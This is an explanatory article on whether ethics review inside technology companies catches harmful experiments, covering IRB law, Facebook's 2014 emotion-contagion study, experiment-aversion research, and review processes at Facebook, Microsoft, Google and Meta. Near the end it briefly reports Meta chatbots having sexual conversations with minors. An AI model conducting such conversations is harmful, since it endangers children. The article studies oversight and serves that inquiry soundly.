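# Do internal research reviews at technology companies catch harmful experiments?

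## What is research review, and what counts as catching a harmful experiment?

Research review is a check on an experiment, usually before it starts, by people other than the experimenters. Its best-known form is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve certain research on people before it begins. Many countries call this a research ethics committee. American universities and hospitals have run IRBs for decades under federal rules. Technology companies constantly experiment on their users, live computer systems and AI models, but they mostly work outside those rules. Since 2014, some have set up internal review, in which the company employs or chooses the reviewers.

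Internal review has no standard form. Federal regulation spells out the duties and powers of an institutional review board (IRB), so an IRB is easier to describe and provides a useful comparison.

### The institutional review board

IRBs became part of American law because of a medical scandal. Starting in 1932, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men at Tuskegee, many of them with syphilis, and withheld penicillin long after it had become the standard treatment. A news report exposed the study in 1972. According to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress responded with the National Research Act in 1974. The Act required institutions seeking federal health research money to set up IRBs, and it created a commission to work out the ethics of research.

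*The Belmont Report*, published in 1979 by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, names three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing the balance of benefit over harm. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it; researchers should not pick subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate. In 1991 federal agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared regulation based on these principles, and substantially revised it in 2017.

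The revised text, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces in *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires an IRB to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can consult outside specialists, who do not vote. GAO counted about 2,300 boards in the United States, most at universities.

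Before approving a study, the board must find that:

- the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects;
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of subjects is fair;
- the researchers will seek and document informed consent, unless the board waives it;
- the plan provides, where appropriate, for safety monitoring and for privacy.

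Each of these criteria concerns the subjects. The rule mentions third parties, meaning people or organisations outside the experiment who can be harmed by it, elsewhere, in a duty to report unexpected problems "involving risks to subjects or others". Under the rule, boards should also not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board that applied only these criteria could therefore approve an experiment that endangered third parties, as long as it was safe for the participants.

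The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse. Studies with more than minimal risk (roughly, more than people face in daily life or a routine medical examination) generally go to a meeting of the board, where approval takes a majority of the members present. One experienced member can review many low-risk studies alone. That reviewer may approve a study or ask for changes, but the board can refuse a study only after reviewing it at a meeting. Some research is exempt, such as many anonymous surveys. The rule does not specify who decides that a study is exempt, and most institutions ask researchers to send the question to the IRB office.

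Officials of the institution may not approve a study that the board has not approved, though they may block one that it has. This is binding review, unlike advice that researchers are free to ignore. The board also has a form of stop authority, the recognised power to halt an experiment already running. It can suspend or end its approval when researchers break its conditions or when subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

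### Why most company research falls outside the rules

Human-subjects research is a legal category. *Lesson 2*, a training course from the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), sorts projects by three questions, in order: whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether it is exempt.

Research here means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator gathers and uses information or biological samples through intervention or interaction. A living person is also a human subject if an investigator obtains, uses or generates private information that can readily be tied to them. Intervention includes manipulating someone's surroundings for research. OHRP gives the example of changing the background noise to see how people's stress levels vary.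 Changing what people see on a screen to find out how they react looks like the same kind of intervention.

Yet a company can run a study that fits this definition without being required to get IRB review. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and HHS gives certain research funded by private companies as an example of research the rule doesn't cover. One exception is trials of drugs and medical devices, which fall under similar Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, whoever pays for them. An institution may also promise to apply the federal rules to all its human-subjects research, as OHRP explains. Federal "support" can include more than grants. According to SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, regulators have also counted supplying identifiable private data or a study drug. A company that pays for its own tests on its own users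 meets none of these conditions.

*The Belmont Report* distinguishes research, which is designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, from practice, which is designed solely to benefit a particular patient or client. Commercial testing does not fit neatly into either category. A firm that compares two checkout pages may want to know which one sells more this month, and can reasonably say that it seeks no generalizable knowledge. The test is not designed solely to benefit a particular customer either. The National Commission, which wrote the report, wanted review of any activity with an element of research, but it was writing with doctors and behavioural scientists in mind.

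### Four kinds of experiment, and who can be hurt

An A/B test shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. Most such tests are trivial, but some can harm the users who get the worse version, which might have a higher price, a weaker safety feature or, as in Facebook's 2014 study of emotion, a gloomier news feed. These users usually do not know they are in a test.

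Studies of user data don't change what users experience, but they can reveal things people had not agreed to share, either to the researcher or to someone who later gets hold of the data. The Common Rule covers these studies only while the data are identifiable, and it exempts research on identifiable information that is publicly available. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) that some commentators worry AI is making it easier to identify people in data that researchers had treated as anonymous.

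In tests on live systems, researchers probe or disturb software, networks or online communities that other people depend on. They might send faulty code to a public software project to see whether anyone notices. The operators and users bear the risk without having volunteered. Under the definition, they count as human subjects only if they are people "about whom" the researcher obtains information. In an example from OHRP, an investigator asks mothers questions only about their newborns, and only the babies are subjects. By the same reasoning, a researcher who records how a server responds is gathering information about a machine, so the people who rely on that server are not subjects, even if the test brings it down.

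Experiments on AI models are a further step removed from human subjects. A developer trains a model, then runs capability evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, often with its usual safeguards reduced. No living individual need take part. The people who can be hurt are third parties, such as the owner of an outside computer that the model reaches during a test, or the victims of someone who later misuses the capability. People whose personal data was used in training also have an interest, and theirs is the closest to what existing law covers. The Congressional Research Service lists as an open question for policymakers whether the Common Rule should apply when researchers use identifiable private information to develop AI, but neither answer would protect the owner of the outside computer.

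### Four conditions for catching harm

For review to protect anyone, the following has to happen:

1. The experiment reaches a reviewer. The share of harmful experiments that do so is the coverage of the review.
2. The reviewer recognises the harm. When reviewers examine a harmful or seriously flawed experiment and let it through, that is a miss.
3. The objection changes or stops the work. A change counts only if it deals with the harm; a reworded consent form may not.
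4. If harm appears later, someone notices and acts on it. This takes monitoring, and a person with stop authority.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how quickly losses build up. Suppose staff at a company plan 100 harmful experiments and submit 60 of them for review. Reviewers recognise the harm in 70% of those, or 42, and researchers heed the objections to half of the 42, or 21 of the original 100.

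| What happens to the 100 harmful experiments (invented figures) | Number |
|---|---|
| Researchers never submit them | 40 |
| Reviewers examine them and miss the harm | 18 |
| Reviewers object and researchers go ahead anyway | 21 |
| Reviewers object and the work changes or stops | 21 |

The catch rate is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%. The reviewers could accurately report that they spot 70% of the harmful proposals they see, even though 79 out of 100 harmful experiments would still run.

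The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of which improvements would help most. Flawless reviewers would raise the total from 21 to 30, full coverage would raise it to 35, and heeding every objection would raise it to 42. The biggest gain comes from fixing the stage with the lowest rate, so the order would change with different numbers. The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent, which is doubtful. If researchers tend to keep their most dangerous projects away from reviewers, review prevents less than 21% of the total harm.

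The fourth condition applies to the 79 that go ahead. If staff noticed trouble and halted 20 of them, the company would have prevented or limited harm in 41 cases out of 100, though some people would already have been hurt in those 20. The catch rate also does not account for false alarms. A reviewer who objected to everything would be useless, even though they would never miss a harmful proposal.

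### Why the true rate is hard to measure

In practice, nobody knows how many harmful experiments there were to begin with, because nobody can observe whether an experiment that a reviewer stopped would have hurt anyone. Penn Medicine, which hosts a project on evaluating ethics oversight, says researchers have studied the burdens of IRBs much more than their benefits partly because harm that occurs is easier to document than harm that a board prevented.

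Federal regulators have not solved the problem even for IRBs, whose records they can demand. Official bodies have urged regulators since the late 1990s to find ways of evaluating whether boards protect people, but GAO found in 2023 that they still had not done so, and no validated measure existed. A board's effect is also hard to separate from the care taken by investigators, sponsors and institutions. Regulators do inspect boards for compliance, but a board can keep good records and still approve a dangerous study. The FDA completed 1,599 inspections between fiscal years 2010 and 2021 and put 4% in its most serious category. The most common failings in its formal letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

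People can also disagree about what counts as a miss. GAO describes a trial, run from 2004 to 2009, that compared oxygen levels for premature infants. In 2013, after an investigation, the federal office concluded that the IRB at the lead university had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death in one group. The office then put its enforcement on hold until it could write guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means, which it had still not finished ten years later.

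APS Observer's *The IRB Review System*, the second half of a two-part article that began in September 2001, rightly rejects counting the problems reviewers find as a measure of how well review works. Reviewers could raise 42 objections whether they faced 60 harmful proposals or 600, and some of the objections may concern experiments that would have hurt no one. The article instead proposes a randomised trial in which a board approves a random half of applications without review for a year, then compares how many problems arise in each half. This would measure the effect of review directly, but it would require knowingly approving unexamined studies. Serious harm is also presumably rare, so one board's yearly caseload might be too small to reveal a difference.

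The Common Rule requires institutions to keep minutes of IRB meetings, including the votes and the reasons for requiring changes or rejecting research, and to let federal officials inspect them. Companies whose research falls outside the rule have no such duty under it, and companies rarely publish their rejections. Outsiders therefore hear mostly about experiments that ran and went wrong, which makes review look less effective than it is. Only the company knows what its reviewers rejected, and judging by those cases alone would make review look more effective than it is.

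One indirect method that experts suggested to GAO is to send boards mock proposals and see whether they identify the key ethical issues. The testers plant the flaws, so they can count how many a board misses. This tests only the second condition, because a mock proposal always reaches a reviewer and there is no researcher who might go ahead despite the board's objections.

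## Which scandals brought ethics review into computing?

A Facebook experiment on its users' emotions, which became public in June 2014, did much to push technology companies towards ethics review. The dating website OkCupid disclosed its own experiment the same year. Computer security researchers had already adapted the principles of medical research ethics to their field in the 2012 Menlo Report, which was not binding.

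### The Facebook emotion study

Psychologists had shown in laboratories that people pick up the moods of those around them, an effect they call emotional contagion. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether this also happens online, through text alone. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook. Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student when the experiment ran.

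Facebook's software already chose which friends' posts appeared in each user's news feed. From 11 to 18 January 2012, the company altered that choice for 689,003 people, whom it split at random into four groups. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. A post counted as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of emotional words. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. An omitted post could still appear on a later load, and it stayed visible on the friend's own page.

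The other two groups were controls. Leaving out positive or negative posts also makes a feed shorter, so Facebook withheld a similar share of the controls' posts at random. Each experiment needed its own control group because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative words. Leaving out a tenth of the positive posts therefore removes 4.68% of the feed, compared with 2.24% for a tenth of the negative posts.

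The researchers then measured what percentage of the words users themselves wrote were emotional. About 155,000 people in each group posted at least once, and together they wrote more than 122 million words. The table shows the difference between each group and its controls in percentage points. Cohen's d is that difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary.

| Posts that Facebook withheld | Positive words users wrote | Negative words users wrote |
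|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 points (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

So users' own posts moved slightly in the same direction as their feeds. The largest effect was d = 0.02, a tenth of what is conventionally considered a small effect. Users also wrote 3.3% fewer words when their feeds lost positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when their feeds lost negative ones.

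### How a tiny average effect can matter

A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word in every thousand. Users who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so the fall amounts to one word for every five people, or about 31,000 words across a group of 155,000. Kramer and colleagues calculated that across Facebook as a whole, even an effect of d = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

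A change in word use is not itself an injury, but a small shift in mood can matter to people who are already close to a crisis. Suppose that mood follows a bell curve, that the lowest 5% of people are in serious distress, and that the gloomier feed lowered everyone's mood by 0.02 standard deviations. The share in distress would then rise from 5% to about 5.2%, or roughly 320 more people in a group of 155,000. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, since a change in word use may not reflect an equal change in mood.

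The study could not show whether any of these people existed. Each user saw only one version of the feed that week, and nobody knows what the same person would have written after seeing the other. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of group averages, but the same average could result if everyone became very slightly less cheerful or if a few people changed a great deal and most did not change.

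The measure was also crude. A program that looks for emotional words will count "I am not happy" as positive. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, a 2014 press account, quotes a critic, Grohol, who accused the researchers of putting too much faith in tools with significant limitations. Roughly 69,000 of the 689,003 users apparently posted nothing during the week, so there is no result for them, and someone in distress might well go quiet. Software did the counting, so the researchers never saw the text of any post. This protected users' privacy, but it also meant they would not have noticed a user in trouble.

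### How the experiment escaped university review

No university board reviewed the experiment, although two of its three authors were at Cornell when it ran. Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014) collects statements from the people and institutions involved.

Facebook ran the experiment itself, on its own users. Because it was a private company, the Common Rule did not require it to seek an IRB's approval.

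Cornell's researchers normally answer to an IRB, but Cornell said that Hancock and Guillory had only joined initial discussions, analysed results and helped write the paper. Hancock had seen only the results, not the underlying user data. The university's IRB therefore concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research" and that it had nothing to review. This closely follows the legal definition of a human subject, because on Cornell's account only Facebook had manipulated the feeds and held the identifiable data. VentureBeat's *Cornell University* noted at the time that Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who went on to defend the study, agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell to review it.

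The last check was the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its policy required IRB approval for research on people and a statement that participants had given informed consent. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper, told reporters that the authors had indicated they had Cornell's approval, on the grounds that the data were a "pre-existing dataset". She had chaired an IRB for a decade and decided that the journal should not second-guess another one. But Cornell's board had only decided that the experiment was outside its remit. It had not approved the experiment or found it safe.

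Cornell's account is also hard to reconcile with the paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research. "Initial discussions" might cover that, but if Hancock and Guillory helped plan the manipulation, they became involved before the data existed. PNAS later corrected Guillory's affiliation to show that she was at Cornell at the time of the study; the original listed only her next employer. A stricter IRB might still have made no difference to Facebook's users. According to *Everything We Know About Facebook’s Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, Facebook ran the experiment before anyone consulted the board, so a refusal could only have kept the Cornell researchers from working on the results.

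That left whatever check Facebook made on its own. Fiske presumed that the company had reviewed the study "in some unspecified way". Kramer said only that Facebook had always considered its research carefully and had improved its internal review since early 2012. Neither said who had looked at the plan or what questions the reviewers had asked.

### The outcry and the journal's response

The paper appeared online on 2 June 2014, and by the end of the month it had caused an uproar. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of a textbook on social research, identifies two main complaints, that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. The paper addressed consent in one sentence, arguing that everyone who opens an account accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy and that this constitutes informed consent. That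 argument is weak, because few users could have guessed from a general policy on data that the company might hide their friends' happier posts to see how it affected them.

In July the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, accepted that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. The editors had thought it appropriate to publish given the information they had. But Verma was still concerned that Facebook's data collection might not have been "fully consistent" with the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out.

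The notice criticised one paper but did not prevent other studies from being done the same way. A company could still run an experiment that a university board might have refused, then give the results to academics, who could publish them without ethics review. Facebook later set up a formal review process, which Kramer promised would take account of the reaction to the paper.

OkCupid drew similar criticism in 2014 when it disclosed that it had given some users false information about how well they matched a potential date. It wanted to know whether its matching algorithm worked or whether people got on because the site had told them they were a good match. OkCupid had lied to its customers, whereas Facebook had only withheld posts that were available elsewhere on the site.

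### Do people object to experiments, or to what is in them?

In 2014, Meyer led a group of academics who replied to Facebook's critics in a *Nature* article, "Misjudgements will drive social trials underground". IU McKinney School of Law's news pages quoted their fear that the "vitriolic criticism" would have a chilling effect on valuable research.

They point out that Facebook adjusts its feed all the time, without asking users and often without knowing how the change will affect them, and few people protest. But when it gives a change to only half its users and compares the two groups, people call them guinea pigs, even though the company could have imposed the same change on everyone. Before the emotion study, some researchers suspected that seeing friends' happy posts made people feel worse. That would mean the ordinary feed was doing harm, and a controlled experiment was a good way to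 find out.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested for this double standard in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about an imaginary person in charge who chose either to adopt policy A for everyone, to adopt policy B for everyone, or to run an A/B test of the two. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated printing the precautions on doctors' badges 3.93 on average and putting them on posters 4.35. They rated an experiment comparing the two 2.74.

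The same pattern appeared in eight of the nine topics the researchers tried, and healthcare workers showed it as strongly as laypeople. None of the descriptions mentioned consent. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed written comments, 18% of the people who read about an A/B test complained that nobody had asked or told those affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy.

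Critics replied that the comparison was unfair. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) ask readers to imagine two desserts, one containing dairy and the other peanuts. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that assigns people one or the other is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. On this view, the right test is whether people rate an experiment below the policy they like less of the two it compares.

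Each participant had rated only one option, so the critics had to estimate this by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the less popular policy 3.44, so they found no sign of aversion. They blamed the results of the other two scenarios on wording. For instance, a director who tests badges against posters seems to be withholding a reminder that might save lives. Meyer's team did not accept that its own analysis was flawed.

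Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then applied the critics' test directly in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. They asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment lower than whichever policy they liked less. Across the scenarios, 24% called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy. However, 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three options.

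A later attempt to replicate these results mostly failed. Mažar (2023) and two researchers from Aarhus University ran seven studies with 5,200 participants, reported in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. One repeated an original study exactly. The other six varied the wording, the countries and the recruitment websites, and added questions. Only the exact repeat reproduced the aversion, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*.

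Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the six variations changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change removed the effect. Participants also had to judge several hospitals on six questions each and may have stopped paying attention. Both criticisms are fair, but an effect that disappears when researchers reword the question is a poor basis for predicting how the public will react to a real experiment.

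Further surveys about medical trials, by Meyer's own group, support her side. Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople in 2020 and 2021 for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated a trial below both of the treatments or policies it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. Aversion was weakest for trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, where participants may have understood that nobody yet knew which option was better.

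A sizeable minority seems to dislike some experiments simply because they are experiments, but it is much less clear that this explains the anger at Facebook and OkCupid. The 2019 studies covered nine subjects, none of them a social network or a dating site, and deliberately compared policies that people found acceptable. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the famous corporate experiments caused offence because they contained something objectionable, such as lying to customers about their matches. This is convincing for OkCupid, since few people would accept false match scores as a policy for everyone. Facebook is a harder case because its feed was always going to leave out some posts. Still, it is not obvious that users would have accepted a permanent feature that chose which posts to leave out by their emotional content, to see whether users' moods changed.

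The surveys also cannot show whether outrage leads companies to hide their research, because they measured opinions about hypothetical decisions, not how companies responded to outrage. The fear is still reasonable. Outsiders learned about the emotion study only because its authors published it, and a company that wants to avoid a similar scandal can keep experimenting and stop publishing. Meyer's comparison with untested product changes does not show that experiments need no review. If an untested change can do as much harm as an experiment, that is a reason to review both.

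### The Menlo Report and ethics statements

Computer security researchers study networks, malicious software and attacks, often on systems that belong to other people, and rules written for doctors and patients were of little use to them. The US Department of Homeland Security released draft principles for their work in December 2011, invited public comments and issued the final version in August 2012, seven months after Facebook's experiment and almost two years before the outcry over it.

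*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012) applied the Belmont Report's three principles to research on information and communication technology. It added a fourth, respect for law and public interest, under which researchers should check that their work is legal, be open about their methods and answer for the consequences.

*The Menlo Report*'s most useful change is to extend respect for persons to people whom the research affects but does not target. A researcher who follows this principle has to consider a server's users before probing the server, whether or not they are legally human subjects. A companion report, published in 2013, uses case studies to show how to apply the principles.

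EPIC (2012), a privacy advocacy group, had objected that the draft's principles were non-binding, could not be enforced, and gave individuals few rights. It urged the department to abide by existing federal privacy laws, such as the Privacy Act of 1974, instead. The criticism was accurate, since the report created no board with the power to refuse an experiment and a company could ignore it without penalty.

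Academic conferences had more leverage, because computer scientists publish much of their best work there. Organisers of security conferences began asking authors to explain how they had handled ethical problems, and some asked whether an IRB had reviewed the work. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement on the research's broader impact. But conference reviewers, like PNAS's editors, usually see an experiment only after it has run. They can reject the paper, and the prospect of rejection may make other researchers more careful, but they cannot protect people the experiment has already affected. They also have no leverage over a company that does not plan to publish.

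## How does review inside a technology company work, and whom does it protect?

Only a company's own staff are sure to know about an experiment before it runs, so a check that could stop it has to come from inside the company, unless the law gives outsiders a say. Facebook, Microsoft and Google have all set up such checks and described them publicly, though never completely.

### Facebook's research review

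Facebook developed its review process in response to anger over the emotion study. In July 2014 academics at the University of Maryland Carey School of Law (2014) urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate whether the company's research on users was an unfair and deceptive trade practice. Three months later Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced new rules. In *Research at Facebook*, he admitted that the company should have considered ways to study the question without an experiment, and that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the plan.

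The new rules covered internal work as well as research meant for publication. A panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff would examine any proposal that focused on a particular group of people, dealt with deeply personal matters such as emotions, or involved academic partners. The emotion study would have met two of these criteria, since it was about emotions and had authors at Cornell.

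Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, described how the process worked two years later:

1. New employees learn the company's rules on data access and privacy. Anyone who does research also takes a course on the review process.
2. Before starting a project, an employee proposes it to a research lead, who is a specialist in the field with training in research ethics.
3. The lead can quickly approve routine product work, such as a test of a button's size or colour.
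4. The lead sends studies of particular groups or deeply personal topics to five experts, and may send them anything else.
5. The five weigh the benefits against the risks, often with advice from other specialists. Research begins only when the full group agrees that the benefits are clear and that the researchers have dealt with the possible harms.

Facebook's review process is stricter than federal law in some respects. An IRB can approve a study by majority vote, but any one of Facebook's five reviewers could apparently hold up a study. The process also applies to ordinary product tests, which usually fall outside the Common Rule.

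The five see only what the research lead sends them, though, so much depends on the lead. The lead's instructions concern a study's topic, which is a poor guide to how much harm the study could do. For example, a test of whether a new way of ranking posts gets more clicks would look like a standard product improvement, but it might make users as gloomy as the emotion study did, or gloomier. Jackman wrote that Facebook preferred to send the group too many proposals rather than too few, but she did not say how many it sent, so outsiders cannot check.

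The five experts were also all Facebook employees. Jackman and her colleague Lauri Kanerva described the group in a law review article, "Evolving the IRB". According to Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, its members included experts in law, ethics, policy and communications. An IRB must have at least one outside member, but at Facebook outsiders could only advise. A communications expert may be good at predicting what will upset users, but is also likely to consider how a study would look in the newspapers. Jackman's list of the benefits the group should weigh begins with benefits to Facebook, while an IRB weighs risks only against benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

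Jackman and Kanerva rightly argued that existing ethical guidelines did not always address the considerations that industry researchers face. Insiders also understand the product better than a visiting professor would. Companies have reasons to keep unreleased products secret, but they routinely show them to outside consultants under confidentiality agreements and could do the same with an outside reviewer.

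Facebook's secrecy about results is harder to defend. Schroepfer's and Jackman's posts describe what reviewers were supposed to do, but not how many proposals they examined, changed or refused. Neither post mentions asking users for consent or watching for harm during an experiment. Neither rules out an executive overruling the group, which federal rules forbid when an IRB has refused a study.

### Microsoft and Google

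Microsoft's research division runs its own IRB for studies on people. A separate programme, Sensitive Uses, covers AI systems that could do serious harm once people use them. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the programme covers a system if its foreseeable use or misuse might affect someone's legal status or life opportunities (as software that prioritises access to healthcare could), cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights (as cameras in public spaces could if they discouraged people from assembling). Employees must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of such uses, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme.

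Microsoft publishes more figures than Facebook did. Its Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 that arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of those 450 involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. Over the same twelve months, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. For these, employees answer a few factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply.

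It is less clear who can reject a project. The 2026 report describes the office as providing oversight and guidance, and Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) called its work on high-risk uses "hands-on counseling". A council of senior executives, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, sits above the office and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Microsoft has evidently rejected some projects, since Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* noted in 2023 that the company claimed to have declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. But a count of submissions measures the reviewers' workload. Without a count of refusals and major changes, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 1,900 submissions led to a change of plan.

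Google adopted a set of AI Principles in 2018 and reviews products and business deals against them. A dedicated team makes the first assessment, and senior executives settle the hardest cases. In December 2018 Google said it had completed more than 100 of these reviews and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition service.

The other review covers what Google's scientists publish. Reuters made it public in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google already checked papers for problems such as trade secrets, and in June 2020, according to employees, it added another review for certain subjects, including China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, insurance, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing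 some topics, according to Techzine's *Google scientists told to portray AI only in a positive light*. Dave and Dastin, the Reuters reporters, quoted an internal page warning that seemingly inoffensive projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

That phrase lists ethics first, but the oil industry and telecoms are topics that could cause trouble for Google. Papers about them are no more likely than others to have hurt the people they studied. Because the check applies to papers, it would also usually come too late to protect anyone from an experiment.

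| Process | What triggers it | Who decides | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook research review, as of 2016 | Any research; sensitive groups and topics go to the five experts | A research lead, or all five experts together | The steps, but no case numbers |
| Microsoft Sensitive Uses | Possible serious effects on life opportunities, safety or rights | The Office of Responsible AI advises and executives oversee | The criteria and the number of submissions |
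| Google AI Principles review | A new product or business deal | A review team, or senior executives in hard cases | The principles, an early case count and an example |
| Google "sensitive topics" check | A paper on a listed subject | Managers, after legal, policy and public relations staff have had their say | What employees told Reuters; Google declined to comment |

### Automated risk review at Meta

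Alongside its research review, Facebook's parent company (called Meta since 2021) has long checked new products and features for risks to privacy, dangers to minors, and the spread of false or violent content. These checks matter for experiments because a new feature often reaches its first users as an A/B test.

Until recently, people did almost all of this work, and a feature could not go out to billions of users until they approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists requirements for dealing with them. The team then verifies that it has met those requirements. People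 still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to ask them.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Meta said in an internal announcement that its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions for the European Union, where online platforms face stricter rules.

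There is a reasonable case for some automation, because reviewers have less time for dangerous cases if they spend their days approving minor changes such as new button colours. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that people can only do so much and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with human checks on it.

A company that sends only risky cases to human reviewers has to decide which cases are dangerous before anyone has looked at them closely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta launches 1,000 features and sends the 100 it judges riskiest to human reviewers. If 10% of those 100 and 1% of the other 900 are harmful, reviewers see 10 harmful features and another 9 never reach them. Almost half the harmful features skip human review, even though the sorting works well enough that the features sent to reviewers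 are ten times as likely to be harmful as the rest.

Sorting by questionnaire may well do worse than that, because the people who fill it in want to launch their products. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* adds that AI cannot make up for flaws in the policies it applies. It cites Meta's chatbot rules, which the company changed only after news outlets reported that the chatbots were having sexual conversations with minors. An automated reviewer that applied the old rules perfectly would have allowed those conversations.

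Meta pressed on. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, gave the company's explanation, that technology could now handle routine processes. A spokesman confirmed the cuts, and the internal memo announcing them said that standardised decisions would free the remaining staff for "the most complex and high-impact challenges", according to Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*. (Content moderation, where Meta checks what users post, is a separate operation. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes similar plans for it.)

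The nearest thing to published results comes from a different kind of review, that of software changes at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that scores each proposed change for risk and automatically approves the safer ones. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 into use. Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents (faults in live services) at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers had to reverse them a third as often.

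RADAR handles changes it has already picked out as safe, and safe changes cause few incidents whoever reviews them, so those figures do not show that it spots danger better than a person would. A fairer test would be to give human reviewers a random sample of the changes RADAR approved, without telling them it had done so, and count the problems they find. Meta could do the same with its product reviews. The audits it mentioned in 2025 may be something like this, but it gave Allyn and Bond no results from them. Product harms are also harder to count, because a feature that helps adults find and contact children could run for months before anyone traced the harm to it, whereas a crashed server is obvious within minutes.

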